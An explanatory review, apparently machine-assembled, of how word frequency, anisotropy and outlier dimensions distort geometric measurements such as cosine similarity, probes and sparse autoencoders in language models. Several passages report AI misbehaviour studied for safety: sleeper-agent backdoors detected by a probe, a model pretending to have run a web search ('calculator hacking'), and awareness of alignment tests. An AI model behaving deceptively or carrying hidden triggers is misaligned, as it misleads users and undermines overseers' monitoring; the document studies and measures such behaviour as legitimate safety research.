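# How token frequency and anisotropy distort geometric measurements of rare concepts in language models

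## Reading a model's activations as geometry

A large language model is a neural network that computes, for any text, how likely each possible next word is. To do this, it computes a long list of numbers for every word at every stage of processing. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent, and they often treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They look for a direction in that space that separates harmful from harmless requests, measure how close two words are, or estimate how large a region the examples of a concept fill.

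People have begun to rely on the results. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained a model with rewards computed from a single "harmfulness" direction. Its outputs were less harmful than those of equally useful models trained with detectors that the researchers kept updating during training.

Word frequency and anisotropy can both distort geometric measurements of a model's activations. A few words appear constantly in training text while most are rare, and a word's frequency affects where its vectors end up. Anisotropy means that the vectors are spread unevenly over the directions of the space, in part because a few coordinates, called rogue dimensions, take extreme values. A measured difference between a common concept and a rare one may come from frequency or anisotropy and have little to do with meaning.

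### From text to vectors

A model's vocabulary is a fixed list of words and word fragments, and software splits incoming text into these items. For example, it may split "photoperiodism" into several fragments (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Each item's starting vector is its row in a large table called the embedding matrix.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that sends the starting vector through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each layer as making two additions to the vector. An attention block adds information from this and earlier positions in the text. A feedforward block then adds the result of a nonlinear calculation on the position's own vector. Writing h(ℓ) for the vector after layer ℓ, and leaving out a rescaling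 step:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + attention(ℓ) + feedforward(ℓ)

A token's activation vector at layer ℓ is written h(ℓ). Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers, and each activation vector contains 4,096 numbers. A ten-token sentence therefore yields 320 vectors, or about 1.3 million numbers.

After the last layer, the model converts the activation vector at the final position into a prediction. The unembedding matrix holds one vector for every vocabulary item. The model multiplies the activation vector by each of these vectors, coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the products to give each item a score, or logit. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. An item whose score is 1 higher than another's is therefore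 about 2.7 times as probable.

### Lengths, angles and spread

Two dimensions are enough to define the measures that matter here. Take the vectors a = (4, 3) and b = (3, 4).

| Measure | How to compute it | Value for a and b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dot product | Multiply matching coordinates and add | 4×3 + 3×4 = 24 |
| Norm (length) | Square root of a vector's dot product with itself | 5 for each |
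| Cosine similarity | Dot product divided by the product of the norms | 24/25 = 0.96 |
| Euclidean distance | Norm of the difference a − b | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The logits in the previous paragraphs are dot products, so they also depend on the vectors' lengths.

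Spread needs more than two points. Add (4.5, 4.5) and (2.5, 2.5), which makes the mean of the four points (3.5, 3.5). The covariance matrix lists how the coordinates vary around that mean, singly and together. Each coordinate has variance 0.625. Their covariance is 0.375, which is positive because the two tend to rise together. The matrix is thus

| | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
| --- | --- | --- |
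| First coordinate | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Second coordinate | 0.375 | 0.625 |

Its eigenvalues give the variance along the cloud's main directions, which here are the two diagonals. The eigenvalue is 1 along the rising diagonal and 0.25 along the falling one, so the cloud is an ellipse twice as long as it is wide. The square roots of the eigenvalues, 1 and 0.5, are proportional to the ellipse's half-axes, so their product is proportional to its area. Volume in higher dimensions is commonly estimated the same way, by multiplying the square roots of thousands of eigenvalues, and a single eigenvalue close to zero is enough to pull the whole estimate towards zero.

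Cosine similarity depends on where the origin lies. Subtracting the mean of a and b from each gives (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). This changes their cosine similarity from 0.96 to −1, although the distance between them is still 1.41.

Distance has a weakness too, because it depends on the choice of coordinates. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that next-token probabilities depend on dot products between the final activation vector and the unembedding vectors, so one can offset a change to the activations' coordinates with the opposite change to the unembeddings. For example, doubling the first coordinate of every final activation vector and halving it in every unembedding vector leaves the model's predictions the same but increases the distance between a and b from 1.41 to 2.24. The predictions therefore do not determine a single true set of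 lengths and angles.

### Three ways to find a concept

Most geometric methods rest on the premise, stated in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), that the concept is present in the activations as a direction that one can read off. This is usually called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong form, in which all features that a network uses are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form has clear counterexamples. For instance, several models represent the days of the week on a circle.

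The weak form is harder to refute but less useful, because success with one concept doesn't guarantee success with another. In a result covered by the survey, Merullo and colleagues found linear representations in GPT-J and OLMo 7B for relations whose members often appear together in text, such as country and capital, but not for relations whose members seldom do, such as company and chief executive. The assumption that models represent concepts linearly may therefore be weaker for rare concepts.

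The simplest way to find a concept direction is the difference of means. The analyst collects examples with the concept and examples without it, averages the activation vectors of each group, and subtracts the second average from the first. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) does this for arguments that a model labels valid or invalid, using the vector at the last token before the answer. The dot product of a new activation vector with the concept direction is its score. The method assumes that the concept shifts the centre of the cloud of activation vectors, and it ignores the cloud's shape. Anything else that differs on average between the two groups also affects the direction, including word frequency if the examples with the concept happen to use rarer words.

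It can still work very well. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. MacDiarmid's team derived the direction from generic prompt pairs, such as a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered once with yes and once with no. The direction identified triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered case scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99 times in 100.

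A linear probe classifies an activation vector h by the sign of w·h + b. Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b to reduce errors on labelled examples. Using a linear probe assumes that a flat boundary separates the classes. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) contrasts logistic regression probes with the difference of means, noting that a logistic regression probe uses every training activation to improve the separation, so it can find a better boundary where the class averages are a poor guide.

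The direction that best detects a concept can differ from the direction that the concept adds to the activation vector. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates this with the features "cat" and "happy". For example, suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) to the vector and "happy" adds (1, 1). A dot product with (1, 0) gives 1 for both. A dot product with (1, −1) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", so (1, −1) detects cats better even though neither concept points that way. A probe may also be accurate for the wrong reason. Barez and colleagues note that word frequency correlates with part of speech, so a probe for nouns or verbs could succeed by detecting frequency.

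A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network, trained without labels, that approximates each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The dictionary usually has many more entries than the vector has coordinates. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard training objective, which adds the squared Euclidean distance between the original vector and its reconstruction to a penalty on the total size of the coefficients. The penalty pushes most coefficients to zero. Researchers call the dictionary entries features and name them after the texts that activate them, such as "Arabic text".

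Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) assume that activations are sums of a few directions. Their training objective also introduces distortions from both anisotropy and token frequency, because coordinates with large variance contribute most to a squared distance and frequent words contribute most to an average over a large corpus. Peng and colleagues defend SAEs as tools for discovering concepts that nobody specified in advance. SAEs have a poorer record at detecting known concepts. Peng and colleagues report that Kantamneni and colleagues ran 113 classification tasks, including variants with scarce labels or one class much smaller than the other, and that classifiers on SAE features did not beat classifiers on the raw activations in any of these settings.

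### Types, tokens and Zipf's law

An average over words can count either types or tokens. Linguists define a type as a word in the vocabulary and a token as one occurrence of that word in text. *Zipfian Whitening* (Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "perform natural language processing in a natural way", which has eight tokens but seven types because "natural" occurs twice.

In ordinary text, counting each distinct word once (by type) gives very different results from counting every occurrence (by token). Zipf's law says that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank in the frequency list. Yokoi and colleagues put "the" at 5.89 in every hundred words of English and "isotropy" at 3.47 in every hundred million, so "the" is more than a million times as frequent. When they drew words at random from the list of types, they got "scintillation", "rubato"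 and "skookum", while drawing from tokens gave them "the", "for", "four" and "of".

Averaging over types, which counts each distinct word once, gives different results from averaging over tokens, which counts every occurrence. The difference affects every statistic that depends on an average, including the covariance matrix. Suppose a language has two words, a common one at (1, 0) that makes up 99% of text and a rare one at (0, 1). The average over types is (0.5, 0.5), and the average over tokens is (0.99, 0.01). Yokoi and colleagues argue that most work on word vectors averages over types without noticing, and they propose Zipfian whitening, which weights each word by its frequency. Activation vectors from running text are already a token sample, and about one in seventeen of them come from "the". An analyst who instead picks one sentence for each word in a dictionary has a type sample,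 which can give different measurements of the same model.

A type also has many activation vectors. Every occurrence of "bank" starts from the same row of the embedding matrix, but the layers add different vectors to it in a sentence about loans than in one about a river. The contextual cloud of a word or concept is the set of activation vectors it receives across contexts, and most measurements of spread or volume are of these clouds.

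### Four senses of "rare"

Researchers call a concept rare for at least four reasons.

A concept can be rare in four ways. The words for it may have low token frequency, which is the number of times a vocabulary item occurs in the training data. For example, "skookum" is a rare word, but its meaning in the Pacific Northwest, strong or impressive, is an everyday idea. The concept may instead have low concept frequency, meaning that it rarely appears in the training data in any wording. It may be rare in the inputs and outputs of a deployed model. Or the analyst may have few labelled examples of it, even if it is common everywhere else.

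Deception is a common subject in text. Words such as "lie" and "trick" are common, and novels, court reports and news stories often describe deception. People also write about deception by machines. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) removed discussion of AI from a training corpus with a list of blocked terms that covered AI in general as well as fictional villains such as HAL 9000. The list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. Only part of that data concerns deceptive machines, but the topic is clearly not rare.

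Deceptive behaviour can be rare. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues counted how often OpenAI's models misbehaved in real ChatGPT conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. One such behaviour was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had run a search. GPT-5.4 did this in 35.2 of every 100,000 turns, or about one in 2,800.

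How rare a concept is in deployment also depends on which inputs one counts. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed explicit awareness of an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations and 26.8% of runs on tests for scheming. Someone who developed a detector on those tests would find its target about 1,500 times less often in deployment.

The supply of labeled examples does not track any of these numbers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts to construct a direction that distinguishes tests from real use. More pairs would have made the estimate less noisy, but they would not have changed how often the concept appeared in training or any effect word frequency had already had on the vectors. Each sense of rarity needs its own remedy, so a method that handles one may fail on another.

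Do token frequency and anisotropy make geometric methods unreliable for concepts that matter for safety and are rare in any of these senses? If so, which corrections make the measurements reliable, and what evidence should an auditor require before trusting the result?

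## Anisotropy and rogue dimensions

Researchers use the word "anisotropy" for two different properties of a set of vectors, and a set can have either one without the other.

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured anisotropy as the average cosine similarity between the activation vectors of randomly chosen pairs of word occurrences. This average is 0 if the vectors point evenly in all directions, and it approaches 1 as they point in more similar directions. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers, it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh concluded that the vectors occupy a narrow cone.

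The meaning of a cosine similarity score depends on the average similarity between random pairs. If the occurrences of one word have an average similarity of 0.95 and random pairs average 0.99, the occurrences of this word are less alike than unrelated words are. Without the random-pair average, 0.95 would suggest that context barely affects the word's vector. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted that average from each score.

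The other definition concerns the covariance matrix. *IsoScore* (Rudman, Gillman and colleagues, 2021) calls a distribution isotropic when its variance is the same in every direction, so that all the eigenvalues are equal. By this definition, an elliptical cloud of points with eigenvalues 1 and 0.25 is anisotropic wherever it is centered.

Mean cosine, by contrast, depends mainly on where the cloud lies. If every vector is scaled to length 1, the mean cosine over independent random pairs equals the squared length of the average vector. The mean cosine is high when the cloud is far from the origin relative to its width.

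An artificial example shows how far the definitions can diverge. Each vector has 768 coordinates, as in the smallest version of GPT-2. The first 767 vary independently with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the last always equals 50. The dot product of two random vectors averages 50² = 2,500, because the products of the other coordinates average 0. Each vector's squared length is about 2,500 + 767 = 3,267, so the mean cosine is about 2,500/3,267, or 0.77. But the variance is almost even, since the covariance matrix has 767 eigenvalues of 1 and one of 0. If the last coordinate instead equals 50 half the time and −50 the other half, the mean cosine falls to 0, but that coordinate holds 77% of the total variance.

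Rudman and colleagues built the IsoScore to measure the evenness of variance and nothing else. For n coordinates with eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ, their formula simplifies to:

k = (λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²)

IsoScore = (k − 1) / (n − 1)

Here k is roughly the number of directions in which the cloud spreads evenly. IsoScore is 0 for a line and 1 for a ball. The artificial model scores 0.999 when its last coordinate is always 50 and 0.001 when that coordinate switches between 50 and −50, so IsoScore ranks the two cases in the opposite order from mean cosine.

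Rudman and colleagues tested the existing measures on synthetic data and found that moving a cloud of points without changing its shape changed its mean cosine. This matters in practice because the coordinates of GPT-2's mean vector range from −32.36 to 198.19. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) criticises mean cosine because it is 0 for any data with a mean of zero, whatever their shape. A mean cosine near 0 after centring therefore doesn't show how evenly the activations spread.

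### How one coordinate can dominate cosine similarity

The IsoScore is a single number, so it cannot identify the coordinates responsible for the unevenness. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found them by splitting cosine similarity into one term per coordinate:

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (|u||v|)

Averaging each coordinate's term over random pairs gives its contribution, and the contributions add up to the mean cosine. If all 768 coordinates contributed equally, each would account for about 0.13% of the total.

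In the artificial model, the coordinate fixed at 50 contributes the whole 0.77. The other 767 products are positive about as often as negative, and their sum is typically about 28 above or below zero. Dividing that sum by 3,267 changes the cosine by only about 0.01. Even two tokens with exactly opposite values on all 767 ordinary coordinates would have a cosine similarity of 0.53.

A constant coordinate at least adds the same amount to every comparison. The damage is worse when a large coordinate also varies. Suppose it ranges from 40 to 60:

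- When both tokens have 40, the cosine is about 1,600/(1,600 + 767) = 0.68.
- When both have 60, it is about 3,600/(3,600 + 767) = 0.82.

That single coordinate can now move the cosine by 0.14, while the other 767 together still move it by about 0.01. A ranking of token pairs by similarity then depends mostly on that coordinate, so if the coordinate tracks punctuation, the ranking will mostly reflect punctuation.

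### The diagnosis of 2021

Timkey and van Schijndel applied this decomposition to four transformers of the time, using 500,000 random pairs of tokens from English Wikipedia. For comparison, they included Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one vector regardless of context. They called the dominant coordinates rogue dimensions.

They also checked whether a dominant coordinate causes the differences in similarity between pairs or only raises every pair's similarity. They computed the cosine similarities with and without the top coordinate and correlated the two sets. The squared correlation, r², is the proportion of the variation in the original similarities that the remaining coordinates can account for. In the artificial model, r² is about 0.6 if the large coordinate is always 50, and about 0.07 if it takes every value from 40 to 60 equally often.

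| Model and layer | Mean cosine | Share from the top coordinate | r² after removing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 0.819 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 0.046 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 0.566 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97% | 0.028 |
| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3% | 0.998 |

In BERT's layer 11 and XLNet's layer 12, cosine similarity was thus almost entirely a measure of one coordinate. The two tests gave different results for GPT-2, where the top coordinate supplied three quarters of the mean cosine, but removing it left most of the variation in place. Timkey and van Schijndel had to remove the top three coordinates before r² fell to 0.232. They reached similar conclusions with Euclidean distance, so switching from angles to distances did not avoid the problem.

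Rogue dimensions also made two occurrences of the same word falsely appear no more alike than two random words in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. After Timkey and van Schijndel removed five coordinates, occurrences of the same word were consistently more alike than random pairs, and the mean cosine did not exceed 0.25 in any layer of any model, so a few axes were largely responsible for the narrow cone.

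Timkey and van Schijndel then tested whether the models relied on these coordinates. They set one coordinate at a time to zero and measured the change in the model's predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. In GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity barely changed the predictions. This mismatch between influence on similarity and influence on predictions was milder in BERT. The rogue coordinates responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text, which suggested that similarity measures reflected punctuation and position and little else. They recommended standardisation before any analysis of similarity.

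Rogue dimensions can matter to a model's performance, so deleting them may not be safe. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, disabled two outlier dimensions in every layer of a BERT model that they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Its accuracy fell from 84.5% to 58.4%, while disabling two random dimensions left it at 84.5%.

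### What outlier dimensions do in later models

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied eight newer open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model 50,000 passages of 100 words and had it predict the next token. They ranked all the activations in a layer by absolute size and treated the top 1% as extreme. A coordinate counted as an outlier dimension if its activation was extreme on at least half the passages.

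Each model's last layer had 3,584 to 5,120 coordinates, of which 4 to 38 met this criterion. Macocco and colleagues measured accuracy with every coordinate intact, with the outlier dimensions set to zero, and with everything except the outlier dimensions set to zero.

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy without them | Accuracy with only them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
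| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 1.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% |
| StableLM-2-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% |

Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. In the first five models, the outlier dimensions push predictions towards frequent tokens. With only its 36 outlier dimensions left, Pythia-12B predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages. Removing only those dimensions raised the number of different tokens it predicted from 7,504 to 11,116.

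The effect comes from the unembedding matrix. A token's logit is a sum over coordinates, so the outlier dimensions' contribution can be calculated separately. In Pythia-12B, the 36 outlier dimensions add about as much to the logit of a favoured token such as "the" as the other 5,084 coordinates do. The outlier dimensions favoured "the" even when it was wrong, as in passages where the model predicted "States" because the remaining coordinates outweighed them. Macocco and colleagues compare the outlier dimensions to a constant term that encodes a sensible default guess.

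The other three models behave differently. In OPT-13B and Gemma-2-9B, the outlier dimensions' contributions to their favoured tokens sum to roughly zero, so removing these dimensions barely reduces performance. StableLM-2-12B loses 19 points, the most of any model, but its outlier dimensions favour no particular token. Removing them reduces the number of different tokens it predicts from 8,029 to 1,821. Because three of the eight models are exceptions, the frequent-token role cannot be assumed in a model that nobody has tested.

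Outlier dimensions do not play this role in every older model either. Puccetti and colleagues found that BERT predicted frequent tokens *more* often after they disabled its outlier dimensions. They intervened in all layers of BERT, which predicts masked words from the text on both sides, whereas Macocco and colleagues changed only the last layer of models that predict the next token. Either the type of model or the choice of layers could explain the opposite results.

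The comparison with Timkey and van Schijndel also needs care, because they zeroed coordinates one at a time, in smaller models, and chose them by how much each contributed to cosine similarity. Cosine similarity can still depend on a handful of coordinates, as they found, but their finding that models barely use those coordinates does not generalise. Removing outlier dimensions may make a similarity score more informative about meaning, but the model makes its predictions from the full vectors.

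### Massive activations

Outlier dimensions are easy to confuse with massive activations. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes these as a handful of values that can be 100,000 times larger than others. In LLaMA-2-7B they occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The values hardly change with the input. They attract attention to their tokens and act as fixed offsets that the model needs.

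| | Outlier dimensions | Massive activations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens affected | Most | The first token, delimiters and a few words with little meaning |
| Number | 4 to 38 in the last layer of the eight models above | Usually four or fewer in a whole model |
| Layers | Most common in the last | Most prominent in the middle |
| Role | In many models, favouring frequent tokens | Drawing attention to particular tokens |

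*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes how attention concentrates on these tokens in the layers after the massive activations first appear. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), the activations emerge within a single layer and then keep a stable direction. Comparing a layer before that point with one after it will therefore show a sudden change in geometry that involves only a few tokens.

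GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, provides evidence that the two phenomena are separate. Its attention mechanism has a learned place to put surplus attention, so it does not need to direct that attention to a real token. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) found that massive activations disappear in GPT-OSS, but some coordinates remain large for most tokens.

Leaving out the first token and the delimiters removes most massive activations but not outlier dimensions. Keeping those tokens can badly distort an average. In a ten-token sentence, a value of 1,000 at the first token raises the sentence's average for that coordinate by 100. Because the effect is smaller in longer sentences, a difference of means between short and long examples could reflect their length.

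### Where anisotropy comes from

The oldest explanation for anisotropy is word frequency. Gao, He and colleagues (2019) found in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* that ordinary training pushed most word embeddings into a narrow cone when a model used the same matrix for embedding and unembedding.

The mechanism follows from how training changes the unembedding vectors. Suppose the model's activation vector is h and it gives vocabulary item i the probability pᵢ. With step size η, plain gradient descent changes the item's unembedding vector by:

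- +η(1 − pᵢ)h if i is the correct next token
- −ηpᵢh if it is not

Training often pulls a common word's embedding towards the activation vectors that precede the word. A rare word is almost never the correct next token, so training almost always pushes its embedding away from the current activation vector. If the activation vectors point in a common direction on average, these small pushes accumulate, and the embeddings of rare words drift together in the opposite direction.

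An experiment supports this for embeddings. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) reports that freezing the embeddings of rare tokens during training reduced degeneration across the entire vocabulary. The experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation because it changed the supposed cause.

The evidence for activation vectors is weaker. Puccetti and colleagues found that in BERT and RoBERTa, activation size correlates with a token's frequency in the training data much more strongly on outlier dimensions than on random ones. For one of BERT's two outlier dimensions, the correlation peaked in the middle layers, and for the other it was strong only in the early layers. They found no outlier dimensions in a protein model or an audio model, whose vocabularies have only 30 to 40 items, but did find them in an image model, which has no words.

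Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, argue that word frequency cannot be the only cause of anisotropy. If rare vocabulary items caused it, models that read and predict single characters or bytes should be much less anisotropic. But those models also had high mean cosines, in some cases higher than models with ordinary vocabularies. Every layer of every speech model they tested had a mean cosine of at least 0.2. Most of the image networks they tested that use convolutions instead of attention were close to isotropic.

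They also studied a transformer block before any training. Its outputs had a slightly higher mean cosine than its inputs, whatever the inputs' mean cosine was. Adding the same vector to every input made attention sharper, concentrating it on fewer tokens. They suggest that training requires sharp attention and shifts the vectors to produce it. In checkpoints from BERT's training, the average vectors that attention compares drifted into alignment as attention sharpened. But the same pattern would appear if the drift came first and sharpened attention as a side effect.

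The title overstates the evidence. Godey and colleagues themselves found an image transformer, MiT, with nearly isotropic activations. Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, then found isotropic language models, the large Pythia models. Their final layer normalisation rescales each vector with learned weights, and training adjusts those weights to make the result isotropic. Attention may still create anisotropy inside such a model, which the normalisation then removes. Still, these counterexamples show that a transformer can work well without anisotropy. Pythia-12B also has 36 outlier dimensions by Macocco and colleagues' criterion, so finding isotropy in that family doesn't rule out extreme coordinates.

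*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan et al., 2026) offers a newer account, based on how training proceeds over time. It assumes that vectors with related meanings lie near a thin, curved sheet. Shifting a vector a small distance t along the sheet takes it only about t² off the sheet's tangent plane. Frequent words stay close to their usual positions, so t is small for them and the curvature hardly shows. A layer's weight updates are proportional to its input activations, so directions along the sheet get updates of order t, while directions off it get updates of order t². The layer then responds more to the directions along the sheet, which strengthens them further.

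To test this, Bernas and colleagues took checkpoints from ten models and found the main directions of the activations in the first 30% of training. They measured how much of the gradient, the signal that determines each weight update, fell along those directions and along an equal number of perpendicular ones. At the last layer of OLMo-1B, the main directions had 66 times as much gradient energy per dimension as the perpendicular ones early in training and 27 times as much late in training. In EuroBERT-610M the ratio fell from 21 to 1.6. Removing the main directions from OLMo-1B's early gradient raised its score on a variant of the IsoScore by 11%, while removing the perpendicular ones changed it by less than 0.1%.

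Part of this result follows from how the comparison was set up. The gradient of a layer's weights is the product of an error signal and the incoming activation, so it tends to be large in directions where the activations vary a lot, and Bernas and colleagues chose their main directions for their high variance. A better matched null would shuffle the error signals among tokens, which would preserve the activations' variance and show how much of the ratio remains. The gradient results fit the account, but they come from observing training runs. Nobody has yet removed the supposed feedback from a run to see whether anisotropy still develops.

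These explanations are compatible, and there are others. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a claim that the AdamW optimiser, the algorithm that commonly sets the size of each weight update, is a major contributor to anisotropy in embeddings. So balancing word frequencies in a sample of text won't necessarily remove anisotropy, because some of it may have nothing to do with words.

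### Does anisotropy harm models?

Anisotropy distorts measurements, but it may not harm a model's performance. The best evidence that it does comes from Gao and colleagues, who added a penalty against the narrow cone during training and got better results in language modelling and translation. But the penalty might have helped for other reasons, and later work has often failed to find a benefit. Kulkarni and colleagues cite a study by Ding and colleagues in which restoring isotropy often produced no statistically significant gain.

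Kulkarni and colleagues ran the broadest test, training 108 small models with 4 to 75 million parameters under different settings. Their main measure was the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, which is high when the matrix uses many directions evenly. The best models tended to have a high effective rank, but so did many poor ones. Batch size and weight decay (which shrinks weights during training) strongly affected effective rank without consistently affecting performance. None of the geometric measures they tried, including mean cosine, reliably predicted performance.

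They also tested the claim that low effective rank makes small models deteriorate late in training. Earlier evidence came from the Pythia family, where Pythia-14M gets worse as its effective rank drops sharply. But one of their own 14-million-parameter models ended with a low effective rank and did not deteriorate. They did find that when they stored the weights at lower precision to save memory, the models with the lowest effective ranks degraded most.

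A coordinate with unusually large variance can carry useful information. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) trained eight models on five classification tasks, then classified each sentence using only whether the coordinate with the largest variance was above or below a threshold. GPT-2's average accuracy dropped only from 81.9% to 79.7%, but BERT's dropped from 83.6% to 69.4%, so the result depends heavily on the model. The training on each task may also have put the information in that coordinate. Still, an auditor who deletes the highest-variance coordinate could delete the distinction that a probe is meant to detect.

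Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024) give a more general reason to expect uneven variance in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, arguing that isotropy is incompatible with clusters and makes linear classification harder. If a cloud of vectors has variance 1 in every direction, and a concept shifts the vectors of its examples by 10 units along one direction, the shift adds p(1 − p) × 10² to the variance in that direction, where p is the proportion of tokens that express the concept. A concept present in half of all tokens adds 25, which makes the cloud strongly anisotropic, while one present in a thousandth of tokens adds only 0.1, even though it separates its examples from the rest just as clearly.

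## Token frequency, similarity and volume

The cosine similarity between BERT's activation vectors for two words depends on how common the words are as well as on what they mean. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* by comparing cosine similarities with human judgments. They estimated each word's frequency in BERT's training data from counts in Wikipedia and a corpus of books.

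### Common words look less alike than they are

Zhou and colleagues' first dataset, Word-in-Context (WiC), contains 5,428 pairs of sentences that share a target word, with expert labels for whether the word means the same in both. For example, "avoid" has the same meaning in sentences about avoiding gamblers and avoiding a ball, while "carry" has different meanings in sentences about carrying camping gear and about sound carrying over water. For each occurrence of a target word, they averaged its activation vectors over BERT's last four layers, then computed the cosine similarity between the two averages in each pair.

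They then fitted separate linear regressions to the same-meaning and different-meaning pairs, so that differences in meaning would not be mistaken for an effect of frequency. Each doubling of a word's frequency was associated with a cosine 0.011 lower for same-meaning pairs and 0.014 lower for different-meaning pairs. Common words also tend to have more senses, so the researchers added the word's number of WordNet senses to the regressions, along with its part of speech and whether it had the same form in both sentences. The frequency effects shrank only slightly, to 0.010 and 0.013.

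These small steps add up, because word frequencies differ by many doublings. The simple regressions, with frequency alone, predict these average cosines:

| Occurrences in training data | Same meaning | Different meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 4,000 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| About 1 million | 0.79 | 0.72 |

On average, two uses of a rarer word in different senses have a higher cosine similarity than two uses of a common word in the same sense. Individual pairs vary widely around these averages, since frequency alone explains only 13% to 14% of the variation in cosine similarity.

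Zhou and colleagues also used cosine to predict the labels. They labelled a pair "same" if its cosine was above 0.8, the cut-off that worked best on the training examples, and were right 66% of the time. Among the 10% of pairs with the most frequent words, people had judged 54% to have the same meaning, but only 25% had a cosine above 0.8.

WiC has only yes-or-no labels and compares a word only with itself. The second dataset, Stanford Contextualized Word Similarity (SCWS), has ratings from 1 to 10 and includes pairs of different words, such as "dance" and "sing". Among pairs with the same human rating, cosine similarity was lower by 0.018 for each doubling of frequency when both sentences used the same word, and by 0.008 when they used different words. After also controlling for the number of senses, the differences were 0.016 and 0.008.

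For rare words, cosine instead overstates similarity. Measuring these errors requires a rule that converts cosines into predicted human ratings. If the rule fits all words on average but rates common words too low, it must rate rarer ones too high. Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, give an example of each error. People rated the similarity of "alcohol" and "chemistry" 3.6, while the rating predicted from their cosine was 5.8. The vectors of these two words filled one of the smallest regions in the dataset. The vectors of "eliminate" and "out" filled one of the largest, and people rated that pair 4.4, while the predicted rating was 0.76. A high cosine between two rare words is therefore weaker evidence of a shared meaning than the same cosine between two common ones.

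Frequency is a minor source of error for a typical pair of words. When Zhou and colleagues predicted human ratings from cosine and a few other features, adding frequency raised the share of variation explained only from 44.3% to 44.6%. Frequency matters more in comparisons between large groups of words, because its effect remains after the noise in individual pairs averages out. If one group is a thousand times rarer than another, which is about ten doublings, the SCWS figures imply that the groups' average cosines differ by about 0.08 for pairs of different words and about 0.16 for pairs of occurrences of the same word.

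### Common words have wider clouds

Zhou and colleagues looked for the cause in how widely each word's activation vectors spread across contexts. For each of 39,621 words, they computed the word's activation vectors in ten Wikipedia sentences and measured the radius of the minimum bounding sphere, the smallest sphere that contains all ten points. The radius correlated with the logarithm of the word's frequency at r = 0.62, so the vectors of common words tended to be more spread out.

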